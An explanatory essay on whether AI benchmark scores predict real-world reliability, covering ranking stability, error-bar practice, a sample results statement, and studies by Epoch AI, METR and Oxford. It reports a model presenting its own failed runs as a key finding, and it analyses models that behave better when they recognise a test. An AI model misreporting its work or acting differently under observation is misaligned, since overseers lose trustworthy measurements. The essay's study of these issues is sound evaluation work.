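If a new test is harder for all models to a similar degree, their ranking stays the same because the gaps between their scores barely change. Suppose two refund agents score 90% and 85% on a benchmark but 78% and 73% on a company's own requests. The benchmark ranked the agents correctly, but the better one will fail more than twice as often as the company expected from its benchmark score (22% instead of 10%).

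Hardt explains that rankings of language models are less stable than ImageNet rankings partly because language models train on different and mostly undisclosed text, whereas the ImageNet models had all trained on the same images. A language model may rank higher only because its training data resembled the test.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, dealt with this by giving every model the same extra training for a benchmark before testing it, which made conflicting rankings agree. The result supports Hardt's explanation. But the method measures a model's potential after training, which has limited value for a company that will use the model as sold.

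The other reason is that modern leaderboards combine many tests, and with some ways of combining them, adding a weak agent can change the order of the leaders. Suppose agent A beats agent B on three tests and loses on two. A's average rank is 1.4 and B's is 1.6. Then a weaker agent, C, is added. It comes last on the first three tests and between B and A on the other two. A's average rank becomes 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B takes the lead even though neither A nor B has changed.

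Hardt's argument is therefore a good defence of using benchmarks to choose between systems, provided the gaps between their scores are larger than the sampling error. It offers little support for most reliability figures, since a buyer who needs 99% success has to know a system's absolute success rate. *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, an October 2026 interview in Quanta Magazine, describes Hardt as believing that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed.

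### What guidance asks for

In its January 2026 draft guidance on automated benchmarks (AI 800-2), NIST asks evaluators to define their objectives, document the test settings, analyse uncertainty and qualify their claims.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft concentrates on capability. The draft treats the number of runs per task as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, while the comment argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement. Whether repeated runs are needed depends on the estimand, because one run per task can be enough to estimate generalized accuracy but not consistency.

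The comment also recommends that evaluators report the worst outcomes and say whether a person will supervise the system, since 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant but not for an autonomous agent. It recommends publishing scores for all four of Princeton's reliability dimensions, but does not ask for an interval around each score.

*Benchmark Health Index* (2026) reprints the conference checklist's rules on error bars, and *Audit Cards* (2025) gives guidance on reporting the circumstances of an evaluation.

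| Guidance | On uncertainty | On other matters |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's draft | Variation from outputs and from the choice of items | Objectives, settings, item-level results, qualified claims |
| Princeton's comment | Variation between runs of each task, worst outcomes | Reliability scores, transcripts, degree of human supervision |
| Bean and colleagues' checklist | Sample size, statistical power, uncertainty of all main scores | Definitions, choice of tasks, contamination, analysis of errors |
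| Conference checklist on error bars | What varies, the method and its assumptions, standard deviation or standard error | None |
| *Audit Cards* | None specified | Who the auditors were, their access, the integrity and review of the process |

A buyer needs something from every row except perhaps the conference rules, which mostly make the other requests more precise. A developer could follow those rules fully and still report a narrow, well-labelled interval around a score from a broken test.

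### Error bars in charts

Many developers who draw error bars make them one standard error long in each direction, a range that covers the true value only about 68% of the time. In the statsforevals post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo argues that readers treat such ranges as nearly certain, and recommends labelled 95% confidence intervals instead. He looked informally at recent charts and found unlabelled ranges from Scale AI and standard errors from Google DeepMind. METR was the only organisation he found that used 95% intervals.

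In one chart, Anthropic attributed the error bars to "bootstrap sampling within problems" but did not state which interval they showed. If the phrase means that only the runs of each problem were resampled, the bars show the uncertainty in accuracy on those particular problems, without the uncertainty from the choice of problems. A label should therefore state the source of variation as well as the confidence level.

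Confidence intervals are the better default, but readers can misinterpret them too. Suppose two agents each have a standard error of 3 points on separate samples of tasks. Bars of one standard error just touch when the scores differ by 6 points, which gives a p-value of 0.16. The 95% intervals just touch at about 11.8 points, where the p-value is 0.006. The difference reaches the usual 5% significance threshold at 8.3 points, when the 95% intervals still overlap, so overlap does not show that two agents are equally good.

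*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, reports 95% intervals and counts how many neighbouring models have non-overlapping intervals. This is more informative than a ranking alone, but the overlap test will miss some real differences. A chart that compares agents should also give an interval for the difference between them, calculated task by task if both attempted the same tasks.

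Arawjo also suggests bars that fade beyond the 95% interval, so that readers do not treat its ends as a sharp boundary. In earlier experiments, people drew more accurate conclusions from similar charts.

### A model results statement

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents, comes close to good practice. It reports five runs per model on each of 100 tasks (99 for one model), and gives separate confidence intervals for the choice of tasks and for variation between runs. The run-to-run interval is somewhat too narrow because it uses the usual multiplier of 1.96 with only five overall scores. If the scores are normally distributed, the interval would contain the true value 88% of the time, and a multiplier of 2.78 would give 95%.

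A statement for a fictional refund agent could read:

> RefundAgent 2.1, at its default settings, correctly settles an estimated 89.9% of the written refund requests that this shop receives (95% confidence interval 86.9% to 92.9%). The evaluator drew 412 requests at random from September 2026, at most one per customer, and before testing excluded 12 whose answer keys contradicted the refund policy. The agent made five runs at each of the other 400. A program compared the final account records with the answer key and passed 1,808 of the 2,000 runs (90.4%). All five runs passed on 340 tasks, all five failed on 20, and 40 had mixed results, so pass^5 is 85% (81% to 88%) before any correction for marking errors. To check the program, two staff members who could not see its marks judged one run at each of 200 further random requests. They agreed with the program on 197 runs (179 passes and 18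 failures), failed two that it had passed, and passed one that it had failed. The 89.9% estimate therefore includes a correction of −0.5 points. Its interval covers the choice of tasks, variation between runs and uncertainty in the correction. A server fault stopped ten runs, which the evaluator repeated; counting them as failures would lower the estimate by at most 0.5 points.

The standard error of the main estimate is about 1.6 points, combining 1.3 points from the tasks and runs with 0.9 points from the check on the program (sqrt(1.3² + 0.9²) ≈ 1.6). Counting all 12 excluded requests as failures would lower the agent's success rate to about 87.3%.

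If the evaluator had picked the 400 tasks by hand, they could claim only the program's benchmark accuracy, which is 90.4% with a margin of about 0.7 points either way.

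## Observation: do scores predict performance in real use

To find out whether test scores predict performance in real use, a researcher has to choose an outcome that matters in that use, measure it independently of the test, and compare it with scores recorded beforehand. For AI agents that handle refunds, the outcome could be the share of refunds that accountants later reverse. If a language model marked both the test and the records from real use, it would make the same mistakes in both, which would raise the correlation between scores and outcomes.

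Few researchers can test whether scores predict performance in real use. Companies rarely publish their service records, and users don't report many of the failures, so someone has to check a random sample of requests by hand. By the time there are enough records, the company may have replaced the model. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than a third of benchmark papers even compared their test with a more realistic setting. In the main studies of real work, people instead judge a system's output soon after it appears, which provides criterion evidence.

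### Weak correlations among leading agents

A benchmark can predict failures well and still correlate weakly with them among the agents in use, because companies mostly deploy agents with high scores. Universities have the same problem when they validate an entrance exam, since they see later grades only for the candidates they admitted. Let r be the correlation across all agents, and u the standard deviation of scores among deployed agents divided by that among all agents. If the relationship is linear with even scatter, the correlation among deployed agents is:

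r × u / sqrt(1 − r² + r² × u²)

With r = 0.8 and u = 1/3, the correlation is only 0.41. Errors in the recorded failure rates weaken it further. If chance accounts for half of the variation in those rates between agents, the correlation falls from 0.41 to 0.29.

The number of agents is also usually small. By the standard approximation, an observed correlation of 0.8 has a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.98 with six agents, and from 0.62 to 0.90 with 30. A low correlation among a handful of leading agents is therefore weak evidence against a benchmark.

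### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its employees' regular work and graded the results by hand. In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

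*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains how an earlier round of the same project was graded. A score is the share of rubric items that the output met, so these percentages are not success rates. Only 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over. The paper reports that every task in that round would have needed revision or rejection if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A report with one such mistake might meet most of the rubric items and still be useless.

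The October round had 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data tools and research planning. According to Epoch AI, each model got about the same context a new employee would, had its own workspace and Google account, and made one attempt per task without human help. The table shows the two leading models in each round and their index scores.

| Model | Round | Index score | Average on work tasks |
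|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | About the same as Fable 5.2 | 65% |

Both developers' newer models scored higher on the index, but only Anthropic's did better on the work tasks. The comparison between rounds is rough because the tasks may have changed and index scores also shift. An earlier analysis, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave the two October models scores of 164 and 166.

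The 17-point difference in November is also uncertain, by an amount that depends on how much the gap between the models varied from task to task. If that round also had 11 tasks and the standard deviation of the gap was 20 points, the 95% interval would run from about 4 to 30 points. If the standard deviation was above 25 points, the interval would include zero. Tasks from the same area may also favour the same model, which would widen the interval.

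The models fully succeeded at none of the tasks, partly because of how Epoch AI chose them. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Dropping tasks that models can do keeps the test useful for measuring progress, but it makes the models seem able to do a smaller share of Epoch AI's work. Even if the tasks had not been selected this way, zero successes in 11 tasks would be compatible with a success rate of up to 24%.

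Models that tie on an overall index can still differ in individual skills, because the index averages over them. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points overall but trailed it by three on software engineering. A company choosing a coding agent by overall score would have picked the model that was weaker at coding. Because the index measures capability, Epoch AI's results are only indirect evidence about reliability metrics such as pass^k.

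### Software maintainers and automated tests

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares benchmark results with the judgments of people who decide what goes into real software. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 code changes proposed by five AI models, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

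The models made 475 attempts at these issues, and 265 (56%) passed the automated tests. The average merge rate was 34.9 percentage points lower, so the maintainers would have merged a little under 40% of the changes that passed. They rejected some changes for poor style and others for breaking other code or not fixing the reported problem.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent either. METR showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they would have merged only 68% of them. To allow for this, METR divided the models' merge rates by 0.68, which reduced the gap to 24.2 points (standard error 2.7).

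Dividing by 0.68 is the Rogan–Gladen correction for a grader that accepts 68% of good changes and no bad ones. If maintainers sometimes accept bad changes, the models' true rate is lower than the corrected figure. METR's standard error also omits the uncertainty in the 68%, which is estimated from only 47 changes. Including it would raise the standard error to about 4.1 points and give an interval from 16 to 32 points. The gap is therefore well supported for these three projects, although four maintainers cannot represent all software teams.

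The study does not show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had a single attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after review. The maintainers also worked without the projects' usual automated checks, and may have recognised some of the accepted human changes. But METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which made the standard easier for the models to meet.

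Models with nearly equal test scores can differ in usefulness. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 issues, Claude Opus 4 on 60 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but METR found that GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse. METR had earlier compared one model's test results with its own staff's reviews on 18 tasks. The human solutions to those tasks changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the newer study, so that study's 24-point gap may not apply to larger changes.

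### Members of the public with medical questions

METR's maintainers judged what a model produced alone. Most people use language models in conversation, where either the person or the model can cause a failure. Andrew Bean, who led the survey of benchmark papers, also led a University of Oxford trial of such conversations with 1,298 people in Britain. The researchers gave participants medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them which conditions might explain the symptoms and what to do next, from caring for themselves to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members could use any method they would normally use at home.

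| | Model alone, average | People using a model | 
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right next step | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group on either measure. Each group had over 300 people, so chance cannot explain a 60-point drop. Some participants left out important symptoms, and some did not use a correct suggestion from the model.

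Neither the models' scores on medical exam questions nor their conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures. The result for simulated patients matters for agent benchmarks such as τ-bench, which also simulate their customers. A simulated customer may give a booking number and a clear request in the first message, while the agent may have to ask a real customer several questions to understand what went wrong.

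Random assignment prevents a common bias, because people who choose a chatbot for medical advice may differ from those who phone a doctor. The trial is still limited because its participants were not ill, it used only ten scenarios, and its models date from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions, so the size of the gap may be out of date, but a score for the model alone still cannot measure whether people get the right answer when they use it.

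### Evidence from deployed agents

The studies by Epoch AI, METR and the Oxford researchers did not test whether pass^k, calibration or violation rates predict failures in service. A company could test calibration within a single deployment, because every request has a stated confidence and an outcome. It would log the confidences and have staff check the outcomes of a random sample of requests. If the sample included 400 requests with a stated confidence of 95%, the standard error of their success rate would be about one percentage point.

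To test pass^k this way, the company could also replay copies of past requests several times in a sandbox and check whether those with mixed results had failed more often in service. A violation rate is harder to validate because it is one number for a whole agent. A researcher would need about 30 independent deployments to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between violation rates and failures, after accounting for accuracy.

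Service records have biases that more data will not remove, and one comes from how people choose which tasks to give an agent. Suppose agent A succeeds on 95% of routine refund requests and 45% of disputed ones, while agent B succeeds on 97% and 70%. A company that distrusts A gives it only routine requests and sees a 5% failure rate. Another company gives B all its requests, 30% of them disputed, and sees an 11% failure rate, so the better agent has the worse record. Comparing the agents on each type of request would correct the ranking in this example, and assigning requests to agents at random would also deal with differences between requests that nobody recorded.

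Changes to the model are another problem. Newer versions replaced both leading models between Epoch AI's October and November rounds, so six months of service records could easily combine several models under one product name. The scaffold may change as well. The company should therefore store the exact version with every outcome and rerun the benchmark after each update.

Incident reports are even harder to interpret, because they usually count failures without counting uses:

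reported incidents = number of uses × failure rate × chance that someone notices and reports a failure

Suppose one company reports 40 wrong refunds and another reports ten. If the first handled 200,000 requests and the second 20,000, the reported rates are 2 and 5 per 10,000, so the second company looks worse. But if customers report a tenth of the failures at the first company and half at the second, the true rates are 20 and 10 per 10,000, and the first is worse. Kalra and Paddock could compare self-driving cars with human drivers because deaths are rarely missed and governments estimate the miles driven. Most AI incident data has neither a nearly complete count of failures nor an estimate of total use. Incidents are still useful for finding kinds of failure that a benchmark lacks, which is content evidence, and a single serious incident can disprove a claim that something never happens.

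### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, in which case even a carefully graded score would be a poor predictor of its behaviour in real use. Suppose a model recognises 60% of test scenarios and breaks a rule in 0.5% of those, but in 3% of the scenarios it takes to be real. Its measured violation rate is 0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 3% = 1.5%, half the 3% to expect in real use. A model that breaks the rule 2% of the time everywhere would be safer in real use despite its worse test score.

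Violation and cheating rates are the most vulnerable to models recognising tests, because a model that recognises a test can follow a rule it would otherwise break. Recognition alone does not help a model solve a problem beyond its ability. It also cannot explain the gap METR found between automated test results and maintainers' judgements, because the maintainers reviewed the same code that the tests were run on. Epoch AI's tasks probably look more like ordinary work than most benchmarks, because each model had a workspace and an account like an employee's.

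An evaluator could measure how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour by placing test requests among real ones and comparing the violation rate with that on the usual test. It is less informative to compare runs in which the model's reasoning mentions a test with runs in which it does not. An odd or tempting scenario may make the model more likely both to suspect a test and to break rules, so the model could seem to behave worse when it recognises a test even if recognition makes it behave better.

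### Where scores track useful differences

Large differences in benchmark scores seem to correspond to differences in usefulness. In METR's study, the share of issues on which a model passed the tests rose from 32% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, to 66% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 15 months later. Merge rates also rose, though METR estimates that, after adjustment, they rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than pass rates. That difference has a standard error of 5.5 points, and it shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the analysis includes only models that led the field at their release. So there is little evidence that the tests are becoming less informative about progress.

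Failing the tests was also informative. METR had maintainers review 31 failed changes covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected an acceptable change (3.7%, 95% interval 0.7% to 18%). This can be reconciled with OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark, which examined only tasks that a strong model often failed and asked whether the tests could reject some valid solution. Many changes that fail a flawed test are also bad. A company could reasonably use the tests to discard code and still have a person review what passes.

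The Remote Labor Index comes closer to commercial use. Its 240 projects come from paid freelance work such as architecture and video production, and human evaluators compare each result with a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the share of projects on which the AI's work was at least as good:

| Model | Share of projects | 95% Wilson interval |
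|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 11.8% to 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 5.5% to 12.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 3.8% to 10.1% |

The best agent scored 2.5% when the index was released, and scores have risen since, so the rapid progress on ordinary benchmarks has been accompanied by some progress on work that clients paid for. Part of the increase may come from better scaffolds, which the researchers introduced along with the newer models. The evaluators also judge the work in place of the clients and do not have to use it themselves.

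In *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?*, Epoch AI expects progress on this index and two similar tests to correlate with real usefulness, but considers their tasks too self-contained. Freelance projects come with complete instructions and files, whereas an employee often has to find out what the client wants. In its own October tests, models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. The chart-making task that Hong and colleagues dropped was of this kind, and Epoch AI now partly automates it.
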